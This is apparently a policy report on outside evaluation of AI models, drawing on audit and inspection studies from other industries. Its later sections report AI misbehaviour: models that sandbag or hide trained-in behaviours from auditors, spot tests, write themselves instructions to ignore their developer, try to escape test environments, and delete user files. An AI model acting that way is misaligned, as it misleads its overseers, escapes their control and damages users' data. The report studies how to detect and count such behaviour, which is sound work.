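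AI models that recognise tests have a precedent in cars. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. University researchers in West Virginia helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The case supports testing AI models under conditions that resemble normal use. But a model may learn to spot tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately. Investigators could also find that software in the code, while nobody can yet read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a program.

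### Who has the burden of proof

Some campaigners against the development of superintelligence object to outside evaluation itself. In their view, when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it won't. Evaluators instead assume that the company may go ahead unless an outsider demonstrates a specific danger. Those outsiders usually have limited time, and the company controls their access. If they find nothing, that looks like permission, and having evaluators may make stricter laws seem less urgent.

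This is a fair description of most current practice, and even of some proposed legislation. Sexton pointed out in August 2026 that the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has since revised in draft, would have required a private verifier to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model. But neither that version nor a related draft required anyone to decide before release whether the model should go ahead, so if the verifier found nothing, no one had to conclude that the model was safe.

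The main reply is that no one can yet prove a general-purpose model safe. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't claim to certify any system as safe, and a company that had to prove safety could not release anything. Some of the campaigners would accept this result because they want development to stop, but for anyone who doesn't, a standard that no developer can meet isn't much use.

Evaluators can also argue that regulators will need working tests and trained staff before they can put the burden of proof on companies. The history of drug regulation partly supports this. Under the American law of 1938, a company had to submit evidence on a new drug, but it could generally sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Congress did not require FDA approval until 1962. Few people would want to wait 24 years for the same change in AI regulation, and it took the thalidomide disaster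 to get the second law passed. But by then the FDA had built up a staff of reviewers, and one of them had already kept thalidomide off the American market.

The FDA and the FAA require a maker to meet a standard of evidence for a limited claim, not to prove that a drug is harmless or that an aircraft will never crash. Both sides tend to exaggerate what these older regimes demand. An AI developer could meet a similar standard for the claim that its safeguards stop novices from getting serious help with a biological weapon. It would have to present its argument and tests, and postpone the release if a reviewer found them inadequate. This would not settle whether the model was safe in every other way, but the company would bear the consequences of weak evidence.

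That approach can also delay useful products. Sexton, who supports compulsory checks, notes that agencies such as the FDA can take years or even decades to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A slow AI regulator could keep useful models from people who would benefit, including those who defend computer networks.

A licensing law does not automatically move the burden of proof to developers either. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model, but much would depend on what the regulator had to do when the evidence was inconclusive. If the regulator had to approve any model it could not show to be dangerous, developers would still have little to prove.

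## What studies in other industries show about outside checks and harm

Aircraft certification and drug approval have existed for decades, but that doesn't show how much harm they prevent. Every new airliner goes through certification, so there is no uncertified group to compare it with. Researchers have learned more from industries where similar firms faced different checks at the same time, in the best cases because the checks were assigned at random. Depending on the study, the firms differed in how their auditors were paid, whether an inspector visited, or how strict the reviewer was.

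### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measures emissions on three visits and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years running, and the regulator could ban a firm for inaccurate reports. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

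Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 factories in two industrial regions, they randomly chose 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
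- Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, which suggests that many were falsified.

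Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The Gujarat result suggests that the terms an AI evaluator works under deserve as much attention as whether the evaluator is trustworthy.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could improve that much and still be far over the limit.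 The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

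Random selection rules out most rival explanations, but the result on emissions is less certain than the one on reporting because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though there were good reasons to think those readings were real.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system got them at the same time. The trial therefore doesn't prove that taking payment out of the company's hands is enough, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would be. A factory that still chose its auditor could choose a lenient one, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody rechecked could take the extra money without reporting more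 accurately.

### Sending inspectors to some workplaces and not others

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. A workplace that has just had a run of accidents will often have fewer the next year even without an inspection, so a simple comparison would make inspections look more effective than they are. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even comparisons with statistical adjustments can be highly inaccurate.

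California's workplace safety agency avoids this problem for some of its inspections by choosing workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

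The injury data came from the compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*, so employees at inspected firms might just have become less likely to claim for the same injuries, though it isn't obvious why an inspection would cause that. The researchers also matched the comparison workplaces to the inspected ones, which gives slightly weaker evidence than comparing all the workplaces entered in a random draw.

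The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme. The foundation Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, summarises the results in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Between 2001 and 2010, the programme used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% on average over the year of the inspection and the next three years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and for those the estimated reduction was 4%.

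This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. But 24% of the workplaces that weren't chosen in a given year were inspected within the next three years, so the comparison probably understates the effect. If the estimate is right, each inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries. An inspection cost the agency $3,400, or $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

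The federal estimate is less than half the Californian one. The programmes and injury measures differed, which might explain the gap, but small studies with striking results also tend to overstate effects. For an ordinary inspection, a reduction of 3% or 4% seems a safer guess than 9%.

### Comparing strict reviewers with lenient ones

Before the EU tightened its rules in 2017, manufacturers could often sell a new medical device in Europe long before the FDA approved it in the United States. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). Adjusted for differences such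 as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

That is a big difference, but manufacturers chose where to apply first, and a company with a risky or poorly tested device had good reason to start in Europe. The Europe-first group also includes 103 devices with no American approval at all. The FDA might have refused some of them, in which case its strictness did protect American patients. The makers of others may never have applied to the FDA. Devices that started in the United States may have reached Europe only after their makers had fixed early faults. The number of alerts and recalls also depends on how hard anyone looks for problems.

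RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a later study, published in JAMA, of which features of high-risk medical devices predicted serious recalls. The study found no major, consistent link between these recalls and the evidence that manufacturers had gathered before approval. This counts against the idea that more evidence before release reliably means fewer problems afterwards. But the study can't show what would have happened without the review, because devices that fail it are never sold and so can't be recalled.

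The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. To treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, an American hospital must either pay a private body to accredit it or pass inspections by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used data on 4.2 million admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by states.

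| Outcome | Accredited | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant under the study's thresholds. The study concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality.

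Both groups of hospitals had outside checks, and the state inspections were annual and unannounced. The study therefore measures what a private accreditor adds compared with a government inspector, not whether checking hospitals works. The two groups also differed in size, since 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about a third of those accredited by the Joint Commission, the dominant accreditor. The researchers adjusted for size, location and patients' illnesses, but hospitals that choose accreditation may differ in other ways. They expected those hospitals to have more resources, which would make accreditation look better than it is.

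The difference in medical deaths is also similar in size to the federal inspection result. Deaths fell from 10.6% to 10.2%, a relative drop of about 4%, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions if accreditation caused it. Arnold Ventures called an injury reduction of about the same size "highly suggestive", while Lam and colleagues, who had a lower p-value but used a stricter threshold, described theirs as no meaningful association. The lottery makes the injury result more believable, but the two results are more alike than these descriptions suggest.

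In a column defending accreditation, the surgeon Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four went against it. Counting articles gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one, and journals may be less likely to publish null results. Pellegrini also argued that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable up to a point, but survival presumably matters to patients even where accreditation isn't designed to improve it.

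*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, included 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards with hospitals that didn't. Well-run hospitals probably comply better, and they would probably have fewer deaths even without accreditation.

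A hospital's choice of accreditor seems to matter very little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference on one, heart failure deaths, which is about what chance alone would produce with that many tests. DNV inspects every year and the Joint Commission every 18 to 36 months, so more frequent visits made no obvious difference either.

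One hospital study suggests that inspectors can change outcomes, at least while they are present. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) looked at admissions to 1,984 hospitals in the weeks around surprise inspections. Lam and colleagues report that patients admitted during the inspection week were less likely to die, and that death rates then returned to their usual level. Because the hospitals didn't choose the dates, the drop is unlikely to be the result of better hospitals being inspected, although they may have admitted slightly different patients that week. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while someone was watching.

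### The cost of checking and waiting

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reformed audits cost about $1,300 per factory, including some of the cost of cleaning up, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They described these figures as far from definitive. In medicine, delay is usually a bigger drawback than the expense of the checks.

TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, for devices approved in both markets, the median gap between European and American approval was one month under a lighter American procedure but 36 months for devices that needed a full new application. If a hypothetical device would save 100 American lives a year, a three-year delay would lead to about 300 deaths. A recall database would not include those deaths, so a study that counts only recalls is biased towards the slower regulator.

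Patients may lose less by waiting for approval than the gap suggests. Thomas Hwang, the lead author of the device study, pointed TCTMD to research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues indicating that European doctors hardly use a new device until trial results come out. This reasoning applies much less to a product that people adopt the day it is released.

Hurrying the reviewer can also make harm more likely. The FDA promises to decide most drug applications by a deadline in return for fees from drug companies. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard reported in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near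 a deadline were later withdrawn or given a severe "black box" warning, compared with 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted having missed four or five warnings in the original data, and with so few drugs, errors like these could change the percentages considerably. Another possible explanation for the result is that reviewers take until the deadline when a drug is a difficult case, and such cases turn out worse however long the review takes.

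Carpenter and three co-authors returned to the subject in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis had clear data errors and left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected the data and included those factors, they found that the deadline effect was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in defending its deadlines, but the criticism is specific enough that the effect should count as unproven. Neither side measured how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so even if Carpenter was right, we couldn't tell from this work whether the deadlines did more good than harm.

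### Why some studies found an effect and others didn't

| Study | What differed | How firms or products got into each group | Difference in harm | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, factories | The auditor's incentives | Lottery | Emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower | A few extreme readings |
| Levine and colleagues, California | Whether an inspector came | Random inspections, matched comparison group | 9% fewer injuries | Fewer claims for the same injuries |
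| Arnold Ventures, federal inspections | Whether an inspector came | Lottery | 3% fewer serious injuries | Chance |
| Hwang and colleagues, devices | Strictness of the first reviewer | Manufacturers chose | 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls when Europe came first | Riskier devices went to Europe first |
| Lam and colleagues, hospitals | Private accreditor or state inspector | Hospitals chose | Little or none in deaths | Different kinds of hospital |
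| Barnett and colleagues, hospitals | Whether inspectors were present that week | Surprise dates | Fewer deaths, temporarily | Different patients that week |
| KFF Health News on Carpenter, drugs | Time pressure on the reviewer | Timing of the FDA's decision | Serious problems in 15%, against 5% | Difficult drugs took longer |

The studies with the weakest results mostly compared one check with another. Lam and colleagues compared private accreditors with state inspectors, and the later hospital study compared one accreditor with another. The workplace studies compared an inspection with no inspection, or at least with a much lower chance of one. We should expect the second kind of comparison to find larger effects, so finding no difference between two kinds of check is poor evidence for abolishing both.

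Penalties may explain more. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a very dirty factory's electricity after an honest report, and the very dirty factories were the ones that cleaned up. This is the best evidence in these studies that penalties matter, because the pattern appears within a single trial. But the researchers didn't vary the penalties, and the estimates for each pollution level were too imprecise to be statistically significant on their own. The dirtiest factories may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

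It probably also matters whether the checker examines the cause of the harm. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution directly. Hospital accreditors look mainly at facilities, staffing and procedures, and Lam and colleagues suggest that this is why accreditation didn't improve survival more. Deaths fell temporarily during surprise inspections, which complicates that explanation a little, since something about the visits seems to help patients.

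These explanations are plausible but far from established, because there are only a few studies and they differ in country, industry, type of harm and method all at once. The most striking ratio, for medical devices, comes from a study in which manufacturers chose which group they were in, while the big federal lottery found a small effect that might be due to chance. From the lottery studies alone, one would expect outside checks to reduce harm modestly, and by more where honest findings have consequences.

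### Applying the evidence to AI

The finding about auditors' incentives probably applies best to AI. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company picks and pays its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial. AI evaluators are in a better position than those auditors in some ways, and there is no sign that the main ones invent results. They are more likely to write an accurate report but word it too gently out of goodwill towards the company.

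AI evaluation could copy repeat measurements fairly easily. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, and a shared fund could pay more to evaluators whose results held up. This would work well for hacking tasks, where the model either breaks in or doesn't, but less well for judging whether a model might undermine human control, because two careful, competent teams could reach different answers. Rechecking also wouldn't catch a report that gives the right numbers but describes them too mildly.

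Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and any of them could take the same standard readings. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and developers have to trust them with secrets. A developer could still let someone else pick its evaluator from a short list, which would at least stop it from choosing a lenient one.

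The Gujarat regulator also had numerical limits and could shut a factory down, while the White House accord has no limits or penalties. Better evaluators might therefore produce more honest reports without changing much of what developers do. Embarrassment and lost customers might partly replace official penalties for AI companies, but none of these studies measured that.

The surprise hospital inspections are relevant to the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If staff are more careful only while inspectors are present, a four-month pilot with a known end date could make the company look more careful than it normally is. Permanent access or unannounced return visits would reduce this problem.

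The evidence on delay is harder to apply to AI. Outside tests of AI models have mostly taken days or weeks, far less than the 36-month gap for some medical devices. But AI models have much shorter commercial lives, and people start using them immediately, so each week of delay matters more. Carpenter's disputed finding would be worrying if it held for AI, because evaluators often work to a release date the developer has already set.

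Of these studies' findings, the effect sizes apply least well to AI. Workplace injuries are common, and thousands of similar workplaces have them every year, but ten years of data from 13,251 workplaces weren't quite enough to confirm a 3% reduction. AI has only about a dozen frontier developers, and the harms that worry evaluators most are rare or have never happened. If outside checks halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. Either way, the most likely outcome would be ten years without a catastrophe.

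## Choosing measures of whether verification reduces harm

AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to judge outside checks by counting them, so a reader has to rely on measures that give results sooner. The table starts with how much work evaluators did, which is easiest to measure, and ends with harm to people after a release, which matters most but is much harder to measure.

| Measure | What it shows | Where the data would come from | How to improve the number without improving safety |
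|---|---|---|---|
| Tests performed | How much work evaluators did | System cards, evaluators' reports | Run many cheap tests of minor risks |
| Flaws found | That at least this many problems existed | Evaluators' reports | Count one flaw as ten, or include trivial ones |
| Detection rate | The share of planted flaws that an evaluator finds | Blind trials on test models | Plant easy flaws, or flag every model |
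| Flaws fixed | Whether the developer acted | Dated records with retests | Block the reported attack but not its variants |
| Expert effort to defeat safeguards | How hard an attacker would have to work | Timed attacks by outside experts | Give the experts less access |
| Escaped flaws | What the checks missed | Later tests, reports from researchers and customers | Stop looking after release, or say the flaw was already known |
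| Near misses | How often harm came close | Company logs, staff reports | Discourage staff from reporting |
| Incidents per unit of use | How often using the model goes wrong | Incident reports, the company's usage data | Define "incident" narrowly, or add millions of trivial sessions |
| Severity of loss | How bad the harm was | Court, insurance and medical records | Settle privately, or rate events as minor |

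A count of tests is nearly useless by itself, because an evaluator can run a thousand chemistry questions in an afternoon and never try the attack that works. The number of flaws found is hard to interpret, because if an evaluator finds 30 flaws in one model and 10 in the next, the second model may be safer or the evaluator may have had less time. Fixes are better evidence because they show that a developer changed something, but in the Belfer Center's study, developers had publicly documented fixes for only 14% of the serious findings.

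### Planting flaws to see whether evaluators find them

A seeded flaw is a problem that someone plants in a test model before giving the model to an evaluator who doesn't know what was planted. The evaluator's detection rate is the share of planted flaws it finds. The big advantage of this measure over the others is that somebody knows the right answer in advance.

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests while the other three were harmless. The other team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers. It caught one, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified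 two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a single team and so few models can't give a reliable detection rate. The team that built the models was also trying to win, so flaws that arise by accident in training might be easier to find. But capable people made a serious effort, and 160 person-hours is comparable to the time spent on some real engagements with developers.

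In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which allowed many more trials. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit to. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many different pieces of text.

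The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The same auditor could therefore report very different detection rates depending on how its test models were made, and Sheshadri and colleagues say it isn't known which group better resembles future frontier models.

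The scoring behind these percentages was lenient, because the agent could make ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right. A developer would soon lose patience with a human evaluator who sent ten suspicions, nine of them false. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and an agent built on a top model of late 2026 would probably do better. Human teams have done better at least once. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, though three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

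#### False alarms and seeds that fail

An evaluator can reach a detection rate of 100% by declaring every model flawed, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms. Automated auditors can raise many of them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, samples of 50 answers from an ordinary model with no planted flaw and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the answers came from asking the model directly about itself, the auditor reported a quirk in 92% of trials. With two other ways of prompting the model, the auditor reported one about half the time. It usually claimed that the model was secretly trying to maximise user engagement, a claim vague enough to make about almost any chatbot.

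Attempts to plant a flaw in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 models from AuditBench against two conditions set in advance, to ensure a clean test of its own detection method. Each model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven of the 13 met both conditions.

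Their method then worked on all seven, a score of 100%. If they had kept the other six and found nothing in them, the score would have been 7 of 13, or 54%. The 13 seem to have been the smaller versions of the AuditBench models, so this doesn't undermine the results for the 56 larger ones. But anyone who runs a seeded trial should confirm that the flaws are present before blaming the evaluator for missing them.

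#### Seven found out of ten

Suppose a regulator plants ten flaws in copies of a model and an evaluator finds seven. The detection rate is 70%, but with only ten flaws the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Ten flaws are therefore too few to distinguish an evaluator that misses nearly two flaws in three from one that misses about one in fourteen. If the regulator planted 100 flaws and the evaluator found 70, the interval would shrink to between 60% and 79%.

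An evaluator's detection rate can be used to estimate how many flaws it missed in a real model. If it finds 14 flaws and normally finds 70% of what is there, the model probably had about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 flaws, so about six remain. Given the interval around the detection rate, the total could be anywhere from 15 to 40. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, because planted flaws can't include the ones that worry people most, which are those nobody has thought of.

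A fair trial would give the evaluator the time and access it gets in real work, include some models without planted flaws, and keep the planted flaws secret. AuditBench is public, which is good for research, but an evaluator could practise on it until its score was a poor guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar models. A developer that wants to advertise the result shouldn't choose the flaws.

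### Estimating the flaws that everyone missed

A second method, which doesn't require planted flaws, is the one biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two evaluators who examine the same model separately can estimate how many flaws it has from the overlap between the flaws each one finds.

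Suppose one evaluator finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first evaluator has found 10 of the second one's 15, or two-thirds. If it has also found two-thirds of all the flaws, its 20 are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain unfound.

Chance alone makes this estimate fairly imprecise. A standard formula gives a range of about 25 to 36 for the total, so anywhere from 0 to 11 could still be unfound.

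The bigger problem is that the calculation treats the evaluators as independent and every flaw as equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Evaluators read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people, and increasingly use the same AI models to search for flaws, so they will tend to find and miss the same ones. The extra overlap makes the estimated total too low.

Suppose the model has 40 flaws, but the methods both evaluators use cannot detect ten of them. Of the 30 detectable flaws, one evaluator finds 20, the other finds 15, and on average they share 10. The data look the same as before and the estimate is still 30, but 15 flaws remain instead of five. The evaluators could not discover the error from their two lists. If their methods are very similar, the estimate can be even more falsely reassuring. If they shared 14 flaws instead of 10, the formula would put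 the total at about 21, the number they had already found between them.

If two evaluators have very different specialities, such as jailbreaks and deception, they will share few findings and the estimated total number of flaws will be far too high. The method works best when both evaluators cover the same well-defined area in different ways, for example if one has people attack the filters by hand and the other uses automated search. They also have to agree on when two findings are the same flaw, which is not trivial for jailbreaks. An evaluator that wanted a reassuring result could count loosely similar findings as the same flaw, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

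Estimating the number of remaining flaws from the overlap between testers' findings would take little effort. Four private teams and the AI Security Institute all attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards before its general release in July 2026, and OpenAI presumably knows which of them reported the same problems. It could publish the overlap without revealing any attack. I would treat the estimate as a minimum, since it is most likely to be too low.

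#### Counting the ones that surface later

A developer can directly count the escaped flaws that are eventually found. The count includes only serious flaws that were present at release and that the checks missed. The two vulnerabilities that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent after its launch qualify.

Other cases are harder to classify. In July 2026 the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded reports that the model had deleted people's files and whole databases without their consent. But OpenAI had already warned of such risks. If the warning covered this behaviour, the checks worked and the company released the model anyway, so a better evaluator wouldn't have prevented the harm. A record of escaped flaws should separately list risks that the developer knew about and accepted, and should count a risk as known only if an earlier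 warning specifically described it. Otherwise a developer could keep any flaw from being counted as escaped by writing "the model may behave unexpectedly" in every system card.

Replaying old cases can show whether a fix would have caught the problem. After one of its models misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI reran a small set of those cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is good evidence about failures the company already knew of, but much weaker evidence about future ones.

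### Counting incidents against use

Calculating an incident rate requires a count of incidents and a measure of how much people used the model. Public databases provide a rough count but almost no data on use.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm from AI of every kind. Its newest entry in mid-September 2026 was number 1697, so it held approximately that many entries. The five on its front page at the time covered two American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, an AI note-taker that added false drug use to a patient's medical record, fake sexual images of a neighbour, and a knife attack that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Safety tests of a new frontier model would have had little bearing on most of these cases. The knife attack happened in 2024 and one of the police cases dates from 2022 or earlier, so anyone plotting a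 trend needs the date of each event rather than the date of its entry.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in news coverage. According to the OECD, coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor substitute for a rate per use, because it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices. The monitor also mixes harm with events that might lead to it. In August 2026 it logged OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team responsible for catastrophic risks, on the grounds that weaker oversight could plausibly make incidents more likely (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)).

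A narrower database, *AI Hacking Incidents*, covers risks closer to those that evaluators test for. It lists 289 reported cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or credible sources suspected that they had. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to that date. The site grades the evidence and classifies 146 of the cases as confirmed. According to the site, its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened.

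The rise from 80 to 177 doesn't show that safeguards got worse, since far more people were using AI and far more were looking for attacks. Only 119 of the 289 entries (41%) name the model, which is the most serious gap for judging verification. For the other 170, nobody can tell whether outsiders had tested the model before release, so researchers can't use the database to compare tested and untested models.

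#### Reports that the law requires

Governments can learn of incidents that never reach the news by requiring developers to report them. California's SB 53 requires this for certain safety incidents, within 15 days in most cases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The state must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, but there is no public count until then. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, for example, but much of the misbehaviour that companies disclosed in 2026 would probably fall outside the definition. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and they treat how to sort that information as one of the law's open design choices.

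The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines that start when the developer learns of the event. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of them: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, so the public doesn't see a count of incidents here either. The code doesn't clearly cover misalignment that causes no breach and no measurable harm.

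#### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI tried to fill that gap on 16 September 2026 by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then decide whether it is ready to disclose or needs investigation. Cases that are ready are published within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

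This is better than publishing nothing, and the six reports contain details that would not have appeared in any database, such as an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. But the company decides what to publish, and outside auditors are involved only in the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that transparency based on companies' goodwill isn't sufficient.

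Ten days after OpenAI's six reports, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The two figures mostly count different things. One of the six reports covers 27 instances of the same behaviour, whereas the larger figure seems to count individual episodes, including failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of these episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies.

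Mills also gives an example of why such a total needs a denominator. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't finish the task any other way. At that rate, the model would make 3,000 attempts in 200,000 runs. A company that ran twice as many tests on the same model would record twice as many incidents and look worse for having tested more.

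#### Building a rate that means something

Only the developers know how much people use their models, and they also have the best means of finding incidents. OpenAI has AI systems search stored conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that ChatGPT did something misaligned. The search starts from conversations in which the user's mood got worse. This finds problems efficiently, but it can't show how often they occur, because these conversations aren't typical. To measure that, OpenAI would have to sample conversations at random and have people confirm what the software flags. Its documentation for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that a flag only means that someone should review the agent's actions, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

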